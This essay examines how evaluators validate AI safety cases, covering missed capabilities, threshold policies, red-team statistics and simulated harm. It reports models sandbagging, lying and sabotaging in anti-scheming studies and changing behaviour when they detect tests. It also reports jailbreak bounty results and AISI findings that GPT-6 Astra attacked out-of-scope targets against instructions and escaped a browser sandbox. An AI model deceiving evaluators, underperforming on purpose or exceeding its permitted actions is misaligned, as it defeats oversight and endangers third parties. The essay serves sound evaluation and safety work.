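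The reasoning about easy attacks also assumes that what is easy for people is easy for a model. METR (2026) reports that the tasks AI systems can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter when the systems have to operate a computer by sight than when they work on software. A model could therefore fail at an attack that people find easy but that involves clicking through menus, and succeed at a harder one that needs only code.

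*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument that covers several dangers at once, with a "red line" for each ability. It cautions that such a case might not be enough even for near-term systems.

### How much a failed test proves

A developer can show that a model has a dangerous ability by demonstrating it, but showing that a model lacks the ability is harder because the test may have missed it. The more often tests miss abilities that models have, the weaker a low score is as evidence that the ability is absent.

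Suppose the validator starts with a 20% chance that the model could give decisive help with a weapon. The tests would miss that ability one time in ten, and a model without it always scores below the threshold. If the model scores below the threshold, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%.$$

If a model with the ability has a 30% chance per year of causing the harm, the overall chance is about 0.7%, below the illustrative limit of 1%. But if the tests missed the ability half the time, the chance that the model has it would be 11%, and the overall chance would be 3.3%.

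The validator needs to know how often testing misses an ability that a model has. This is hard to measure because, if no model has shown the dangerous ability yet, testers have no model that certainly has it to test. Testers could instead train a model in a harmless skill, teach it to hide the skill, and see whether colleagues can find it. The validator would then have to assume that a dangerous ability is no harder to find than the harmless one.

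The number of tasks matters too. If a model fails 40 independent puzzles out of 40, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still 7%. At that rate, an attacker who used it against 50 similar targets would have a 98% chance of getting into at least one. The model should therefore fail at tasks much easier than the real attack. Clymer and colleagues call this a "margin of safety" and suggest measuring it by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and on the task's separate parts.

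### Ability that testers fail to bring out

A model's score depends on how testers use it. They can write better instructions, give it tools such as a web browser, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets it work through a long task in steps. They can also fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues say that each of these can greatly improve performance. They would match the effort to the attacker, so testing for misuse by amateurs takes less effort than testing for misuse by states. For the most capable attackers, testers should keep improving their methods until the gains become small, and independent reviewers should read the transcripts.

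Fine-tuning on human demonstrations provides some of the best evidence that a model cannot do a harmful task, because a model that still fails after being shown the solution probably lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues give several reasons why such a model might still have it. The training may go wrong or use too few examples, or the model may be able to do the task only in a way that the examples don't show. A very advanced system might even resist the training. They conclude that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of when fine-tuning reveals an ability.

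Even perfect testing shows only what a model can do with the techniques known at the time. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, substantially raised the abilities of language models without changing the models. Someone may discover a similar technique after release. The developer can watch for such discoveries and withdraw the model, but withdrawal works only if nobody has stolen or downloaded the model. Otherwise the safety margin has to be large enough to cover improvements that nobody has thought of yet.

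### Models that notice the test

A system sandbags when it performs below its real ability in a test. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated deliberate sandbagging as hypothetical and thought the leading models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Ten months later, researchers reported seeing it in experiments.

The experiments come from a joint study described in Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Apollo Research tests AI models for deception. The researchers looked for covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They never told the models to act covertly, but put them in situations where covert action would help them reach a goal. They found covert actions, including sandbagging,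 lying and sabotage, in models from several companies.

They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and apply written rules against deception before acting. To check whether the training carried over to new situations, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Other researchers had built these evaluations separately from the training material. They also counted how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested.

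| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Mentions of a test before training | Mentions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, but the models also mentioned being tested more often. To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

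The test awareness that the models express can't explain all of the improvement. Even if every o3 sample that mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, o3's rate of covert actions after training would have been 4.9%, still far below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. But a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and nobody knows how often that happens.

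In conversations resembling real use of ChatGPT, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured this differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, and suggests awareness of testing as one possible reason for the smaller effect.

Awareness also grew without training against deception. During an experimental training run meant only to improve abilities, the share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Apollo Research did not think 2025 models were capable of the most worrying kinds of deception, partly because the models often misjudged a test's purpose. But the trend weakens inability arguments, which depend on the model doing its best in the test. A model that could reliably tell tests from real use could fail the test on purpose and still help an attacker.

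Fine-tuning is a partial defence. Goemans and colleagues think a model trained to use a skill could keep hiding it only after a sudden jump in ability. Developers now treat the problem as real. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

### Tests that models have outgrown

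An inability argument also needs tests that the model can fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures ability by how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. METR times human experts on the tasks, which are mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

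The reason is a shortage of long tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, but only to 31 (METR, 2026). None takes more than 30 hours. METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, fitting a different reasonable curve can also lower the estimate by up to 35%.

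A validator needs evidence of the upper limit of a model's capability, but a model that completes nearly all of the tasks has shown only a lower limit. A top score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the proxy tasks are meant to be easier than the real harm, but the test can no longer support the argument that the model is incapable of it. The developer then has to find harder tests or rely on judgement. According to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview reached the ceiling on many tests, so the company's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low involved judgement calls.

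### Thresholds that developers reached in 2026

A developer relies on an inability argument until its model reaches the capability threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Several models reached such thresholds in 2026.

A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. This correctly put the burden of proof on showing that the model lacks the ability, since an inability argument fails as soon as the developer can't rule the ability out.

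On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to be given that designation (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

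OpenAI still released the model, relying instead on a control argument (safeguards and restricted access) and a trustworthiness argument (evidence that Astra stays within its instructions). In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model that recognised the trap would also have scored zero.

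Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.

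CB-1 matters more for the weapon harm in this example because a known weapon can easily kill more than 50 people. A validator therefore can't approve these models by arguing that they lack the knowledge to help.

The finding on CB-2 also depends on where Anthropic sets the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policy changes, reports that the older wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the newer wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the newer standard sounds harder to meet, and a model could greatly speed up a team of experts without meeting it.

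Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, used to commit the company to delaying development that might be dangerous. Under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. It now publishes regular risk reports, which outside experts are to review, and a roadmap of planned safety measures.

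The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, though he credits it with saying so openly. He also reports Anthropic's assessment that the earlier policy had led to stronger safeguards and encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies, but had not produced agreement on how much risk the models pose. In a second post, Mowshowitz describes the new policy as based on flexibility and a "strong argument", so that outsiders mostly have to trust the company. A validator can check a fixed threshold more easily than a general argument, although fixed thresholds help less once models reach the maximum score on the tests.

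In November, Anthropic declared that AI had met a threshold for doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve, before its tests showed this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic judged in its 9 November report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole. Acting on a forecast makes sense if tests tend to detect an ability late.

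On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### Whether the frameworks claim too much

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that AI developers promise more in their policies on dangerous abilities than tests can deliver. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous, published the essay in a series that presents its authors' own views. The essay reviews policies from five companies, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised theirs.

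Collman and colleagues mainly argue that a test shows the least a model can do, while companies' policies treat the result as the most it can do. The policies' wording often hides this difference. For example, Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, when it could only mean models it had assessed as posing them. Collman and colleagues found no policy that properly allowed for the chance that tests miss an ability, and none that stated how much risk the company would accept.

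Collman and colleagues also doubt that a list of thresholds can ever be complete. Google DeepMind looked for the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a given harm. But Collman and colleagues think that deep practical knowledge of biology, a talent for learning new skills, or skill at planning and delegating could each be enough to create a dangerous pathogen. Since abilities tend to improve together, a model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed an unlisted one.

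They want developers to publish numbers for the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the chance that tests miss something. They accept that these numbers may be guesses, and point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure.

Goemans and colleagues had already given what is probably the best reply. They chose a qualitative standard for acceptable risk because nobody can yet reliably check a numerical one, and attaching test scores to a number would suggest precision that doesn't exist. They also don't claim certainty, since their template lists the ways each step can fail.

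Collman and colleagues are right that a low score is not an upper limit on ability. This matters less when the margin is wide. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and few people would want a formal estimate of the miss rate before agreeing. Near a threshold it matters a great deal, as in the earlier calculation, where raising the miss rate from one in ten to one in two moved the risk from below the limit to more than three times the limit. A validator can use guessed numbers to learn how much the miss rate matters, even without trusting the calculated risk. Goemans and colleagues seem open to this kind of calculation, because they suggest that future versions give each claim a probability and carry it through the argument.

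### How quickly a margin disappears

AISI considers the inability argument good for systems with low enough abilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, small errors from weak elicitation, a badly placed threshold or sandbagging start to matter.

Suppose an attack would take an expert 100 hours, and the tested model completes half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, which leaves a margin of a factor of 20. If the length of task that newer models can complete doubles every four months, the margin will be gone in about 17 months. If the measurement is also too low by a factor of two and better tools triple the length of task a model can complete, the margin shrinks to a factor of 3.3 and lasts about seven months. It lasts even less time if an attacker will accept a one-in-20 chance of success.

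The developer therefore has to repeat the argument for every new model, with harder tests and less room for error each time. Once a model is too capable for this argument, the developer can still claim, as part of a control argument, that the model cannot cause the harm while safeguards are in place. Clymer and colleagues would require evidence that neither the users nor the model can get around those safeguards. Testers look for this evidence by trying to get around the safeguards themselves.

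## What it shows when testers fail to break the safeguards

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system or its safeguards fail. For the weapon harm, they play the attacker and try to get help that the model should refuse. If they don't succeed, the validator has another record with no failures. This record is better evidence about attackers than a year of ordinary use, but it is harder to turn into a probability.

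### Searching instead of sampling

The rule of three applies when the attempts are a random sample of later use, but testers start with whatever they think will work, watch how the system responds, and adjust the next attempt. If one ordinary request in a billion triggers a weakness, a million random requests would have a 0.1% chance of exposing it, but a skilled tester might find it in an afternoon.

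When testers look for a way to break the safeguards and find none, that is much weaker evidence than finding one. The same is true of tests of ability. Finding a weakness proves that the safeguards can fail and that an attacker could find it too, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into it, because the testers were looking for it.

A simple model shows how far such a search goes. Suppose testers with a certain level of skill need $T$ hours of work on average to find a way past the safeguards, and their chances are the same in every hour. The probability that they find nothing in $h$ hours is

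$$e^{-h/T},$$

which is below 5% whenever $T$ is less than about $h/3$. After 3,000 hours without success, the validator can say with 95% confidence that testers like these would need more than 1,000 hours on average.

That is a claim about effort, so the risk depends on how much effort attackers put in. If 1,000 attackers as skilled as the testers spend 20 hours each, they spend 20,000 hours in total. At one success per 1,000 hours, they would find about 20 ways through. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, $T$ would have to be about 100 times the attackers' total hours. To show that, the testers would have to search without success for about 300 times the attackers' total, which is six million hours, or 3,000 people working full time for a year. A developer can accept more than a 1% chance here, because getting past the safeguards is only one step toward an attack. But no practical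 amount of searching would show that attackers can't get through.

The model also gives every hour of searching equal weight. In practice, the result depends on the testers' skill, how much of the system they can see, how long they pursue one idea, and what they gain by succeeding.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

When testers do find failures, the validator can use them to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, with kinds of program behaviour in place of species. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in $n$ attempts, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt shows a new kind is

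$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose 1,000 attempts reveal 12 kinds of failure, and four of these appear only once. The estimate is $4/1{,}000$, or 0.4%, because exactly four attempts each revealed something that the other 999 did not. The eight kinds that appeared repeatedly don't count, because the other attempts would still have revealed them. Testers don't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is to calculate this.

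The estimate is rough because it is based on four events. Allowing for chance in that number gives a range of about 0.1% to 1%. Even at 0.4%, there is a 98% chance that at least one new kind will turn up in the next 1,000 attempts.

If the testers found no failures, $f_1$ is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to get an upper limit by also sorting the harmless behaviour into kinds. A failure would then be a kind not yet seen, so its probability can't exceed the probability of seeing any new kind. If 30 harmless kinds each appeared exactly once in 1,000 attempts, the limit is about 3%. The rule of three gives 0.3% for the same record, so the extra sorting only helps when very few kinds appeared once.

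All this assumes that the next attempt comes from the same source as the previous ones, which isn't true if an attacker changes approach. If the first 1,000 attempts were all variations on a few ideas, the 0.4% applies only to more variations on those ideas. Somebody with a new idea could find a new kind of failure on the first try.

Testers can also lower the estimate without making the system safer. If they repeat each of the four failures that appeared only once, to confirm it, every kind of failure will have appeared at least twice and the estimate drops to zero. The estimate also changes if they group the failures into broader or narrower kinds.

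The formula also doesn't account for severity. The 12 known kinds of failure might all be rude or mildly inaccurate answers, while the 13th might be help that somebody needs to build a weapon. A validator can use the estimate to judge whether a particular search has stopped producing new failures, but not how much harm the worst remaining failure would cause.

### Anthropic's public tests

Some of the best-documented attempts to break safeguards targeted Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal one works on nearly every question in a field. In this test, it had to get detailed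 answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people actively tested a prototype over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak. But it refused so many harmless requests that it might not have been practical to release.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try a similar test with eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days, nobody got through all eight. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. If the test had ended after five days, it would have recorded no complete break of the safeguards. Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day, and it paid the four a total of \$55,000, so we can't tell whether the money or the extra time led to their success.

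A third exercise tested a newer version of the filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of work and 198,000 attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal only if it gets the model to answer all eight target questions in about as much detail as a model without safeguards would.

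The right-hand column of the table applies the simple model of searching to these results.

| Exercise | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks found | Average search time that the result supports (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited testers | 4,720 | 0 | More than 1,600 hours |
| Public test, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | More than 780 hours |
| Newer filters | 1,700 | 0 | More than 570 hours |

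The newer filters have the weakest result in the table because the search was shorter. Anthropic calls them its most robust system because testers found fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per query than with any other technique it had evaluated. That may well be right, but one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is also consistent with a true rate of one in 42,000. The zero in the first row and the one in the second are also compatible. If it took testers 3,700 hours on average to find something, they would still have a 28% chance of finding nothing in 4,720 hours.

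The testing hours are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs and gave a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which puts the limit in the first row between about 1,100 and 2,500 hours. For the public test, Anthropic counted only the hours of the 339 people who got past at least one question. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours, and including everyone would make the safeguards look nearly three times as hard to break, although most of the added people were probably just curious.

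The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas somebody building a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and repair weaknesses. But a real attacker may have a stronger motive than a \$20,000 reward and more than a week to try.

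### How much depends on who searches

AISI's testers have needed far less time than the participants in Anthropic's tests, though the two groups attacked different systems. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025. The time its testers needed for a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. Davies, who leads the AISI team, gives an example in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) of a rise from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that his team had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

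This is progress for the defenders, since seven hours of expert work will put off many casual attackers. It also makes total testing hours hard to interpret on their own. It would be impressive if a new system withstood 3,000 hours of attempts by a team that usually succeeds within seven. The same total from 300 beginners might mean that none of them got far enough to threaten the system.

Test results also depend on how much access the testers have. Davies found that models whose files anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than models available only through their developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped the testers understand how the product was built. They later found two flaws that at first seemed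 useless to an attacker, but after more analysis they combined the flaws with another weakness into an attack that worked about half the time. A report written after the first analysis would have recorded no usable weakness.

Published results for a defence often come from attacks that its designers already knew about. Adaptive testers study the defence first and design their attacks around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences with good published results failed against adaptive testers. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so attackers may not always need many hours of human work. A validator should therefore give little weight to a high score against a fixed list of attacks, except as a check that old weaknesses haven't returned.

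AI models can also search for ways past safeguards. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, at a median cost of \$168. Anyone who had tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen no break-ins, more because of the model's limits than the network's strength.

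### Simulated harm in place of real outcomes

A tester who gets a dangerous answer has observed one step towards harm. For harms caused by AI agents, testers can let the whole event happen in a simulation. The validator could then count simulated harms instead of real ones.

AISI did this before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It tested whether the model would attack targets outside the limits of a cybersecurity test (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people install. Other language models simulated everything Astra dealt with, so none of its actions reached a real system. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, filters meant to block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

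Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope simulated targets in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, although Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests.

Even in a simulation, deciding what counted as a failure took some judgement. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A lenient assessor might excuse some of those runs, but AISI thought the actions still broke the instructions.

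The 29.2% comes from a search for a known kind of failure in conditions where it seemed likely, so it is not the chance that Astra will attack somebody on an ordinary day. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. Some scenarios began with the kind of summary of earlier work that had played a part in a real incident during AISI's testing. The model running the simulation could also return to an earlier point and try a different approach.

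OpenAI reports that when it simulated more than 54,000 ordinary work tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's scenarios, by contrast, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be true because a model can behave better in routine work and worse in a few unusual situations. The unusual situations matter more for a harm that must never occur, but the validator would still need data like OpenAI's to estimate how often they arise.

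### What transfers from a simulation to the world

The simulation shows most clearly that Astra will sometimes choose such an attack in certain circumstances. This refutes any claim that the model always stays within its instructions. Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems in OpenAI's own test, but that test could not have supported the claim because it covered a different situation.

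The effect of changing the circumstances may transfer too. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that attacks became much rarer but didn't stop when AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope. There is similar evidence from a real incident. AISI reports that earlier in 2026 it gave seven models access to the live internet in 122 cybersecurity runs, and that in ten of those runs the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions outside the simulated networks. The agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet, and OpenAI says AISI identified this as a possible cause. But AISI designed the later simulation with this incident in mind, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

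The rate is much less likely to hold outside a simulation. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have detected that its surroundings were simulated. Detecting this could lower the rate, as it did in the tests of o3, or raise it, if the model attacks because it thinks nobody can get hurt. AISI concluded only that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation.

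AISI's researchers thought OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. If the filters stopped 99% of the completed attacks, 0.3% of runs in the same scenarios would still end in one.

An attack that succeeds in a simulation may also fail in the real world, where people notice and respond. According to AISI's report on the live incident, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the attempts were unsuccessful and caused no known harm. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and that some standard Windows protections were off. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended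 organisation.

But a simulation can also understate the danger. AISI described the models' results as a minimum, pointing out that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve them.

Comparing simulations with precursors would be the best way to learn how well a simulated rate transfers to real use. If a developer tested the same model on simulated tasks and monitored real ones, and it crossed minor boundaries in 5% of the simulated tasks and 1% of the real ones, the validator would have some basis for adjusting the simulated figure. That adjustment might not hold for severe harms, since a model may treat them differently from minor ones. AISI also acknowledged that its approach starts from past incidents, and that finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown remains an open problem.

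Simulation helps less with the weapon harm. A simulated computer can respond to a command much as a real one would, but building a weapon requires materials, equipment and a person with practical skill. In a simulation, that person would succeed or fail according to rules the developer wrote. The simulated attack would therefore repeat the developer's assumptions about the hardest steps instead of testing them.

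### What a red-team report must state

A validator can use a red-team result only if the report describes the search well enough to show what finding nothing means. The report must identify the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and which safeguards were on, because results can change with the next release. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks declined.

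The report also has to describe the testers: how many there were, what they had broken before, how many hours they worked (as a range if this is an estimate), what they could see of the system, and who chose and paid them. The same testers should attack a system with a known weakness. If they can't break that one either, their failure to break the new system is little evidence that its safeguards work.

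The report must say what counted as success, and the testers should decide this before they start. Anthropic's first test shows how much the result depends on the definition. No submission contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. For the weapon harm, he has a point, because someone stuck on one step may need only one answer. The report should therefore list partial successes too.

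It should also say how the testers judged the answers and how often those judgments were wrong. In Anthropic's public test, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had been run again. Even this small error rate matters to a validator looking for a single success among thousands of attempts.

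The full list of failures should show how many times each kind appeared and separate new discoveries from repeats, because nobody can calculate a Good-Turing estimate without that information. It should also include failures outside the filters. One participant in Anthropic's first test seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in how Anthropic had connected the filter to the model. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it against the filter, which was reasonable for a study of the filter. A validator judging the whole system should count it, because an attacker can exploit the failure whichever part caused it. If the developer repairs a weakness, the report should record whether the testers attacked the repaired version and for how long.

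Finally, the report must include when and why the testers stopped. A search that ended on a planned date is easier to interpret than one the developer ended while the testers had not yet broken the safeguards.

A usable result for the weapon claim might read, "In March, 60 paid testers spent 2,400 hours attacking this release with all its safeguards on. Twenty of them had broken the previous release. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions, but two people got answers to three." The validator can conclude from this that such testers would need more than 800 hours on average to get all eight answers. The validator should also ask what somebody could do with answers to only three of the questions.

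## Challenging the evidence when there are no outcomes to check it against

A validator of the weapon claim has to rely heavily on expert judgement, for example about how many people want a weapon or whether the red team was as skilled as real attackers. Banks use expert judgement too, but according to the 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, outcomes analysis helps to evaluate its quality when a model depends heavily on it. Neither the developer nor the validator has that check for a harm that must never occur. If the developer puts the yearly chance of the harm at 0.1% and the validator puts it at 2%, a year without an attack is almost equally likely under both estimates.

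The remaining check is effective challenge, which banks use alongside back-tests. For harms that must never occur, it has to replace back-tests, so somebody also needs to find out whether the challengers would notice a mistake.

### What a challenger attacks

A safety case gives the challenger something specific to challenge, because it consists of claims, evidence and arguments that connect the two. One claim might be that skilled testers need more than 800 hours on average to get past the safeguards. The evidence might be a log of 2,400 hours of testing without success. The argument explains why the log supports the claim, for instance because the testers kept trying new ideas and the developer didn't change the safeguards during the testing.

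People often leave out the argument linking evidence to a claim because the connection seems obvious. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found such a gap in the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, where the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Engineers try to prevent this by drawing the safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, one common format, each goal branches into smaller goals until every branch ends in a reference to data. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this format.

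A challenger records each reason for doubt as a defeater and notes what would settle it. A doubt can concern the claim, the evidence or the argument.

| Target | Doubt | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Outsiders may already have a way past the safeguards | A search of the forums where people trade jailbreaks |
| Evidence | The automatic grader may have missed dangerous answers | Experts regrade 500 answers chosen at random |
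| Argument | The testers may not know which answers a weapon maker needs | A second round with testers who have laboratory experience |

Doubts about the argument are the easiest to miss, because the conclusion may not follow even if the log is accurate and the testers are honest. For example, UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* says that a developer who cites a red team's failure to break something also has to argue that the team was capable enough and had a good reason to try.

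Each doubt stays on the list until somebody answers it, and the list records who accepted the answer. A validator can still approve a system with open doubts, but the decision-maker can see what they are.

### Objections to safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He thinks this would be bad for their judgement and would rather they collected evidence about the risks.

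In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that they had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe.

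Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and reply that it misuses the method. In their view, a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks from the start of development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. That fairly describes the ideal, but the Nimrod's engineers were also supposed to produce a proper case. Joshua Clymer gives a better reply, which is that thinking about safety cases made him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. The exercise may well help some people think more clearly and have the opposite effect on others.

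A developer can reduce the bias by having someone else argue that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read such an argument, called a "risk case", alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But those authorities regulate industries that learn from accidents. Where no outcome will expose a one-sided safety case, it seems worth paying someone to write a risk case.

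Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In engineering, a safety case covers a system from design to retirement. AI researchers mostly write one for a finished model, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. An AI developer could similarly remove material about weapons from the training data and explain in the safety case how much that helps.

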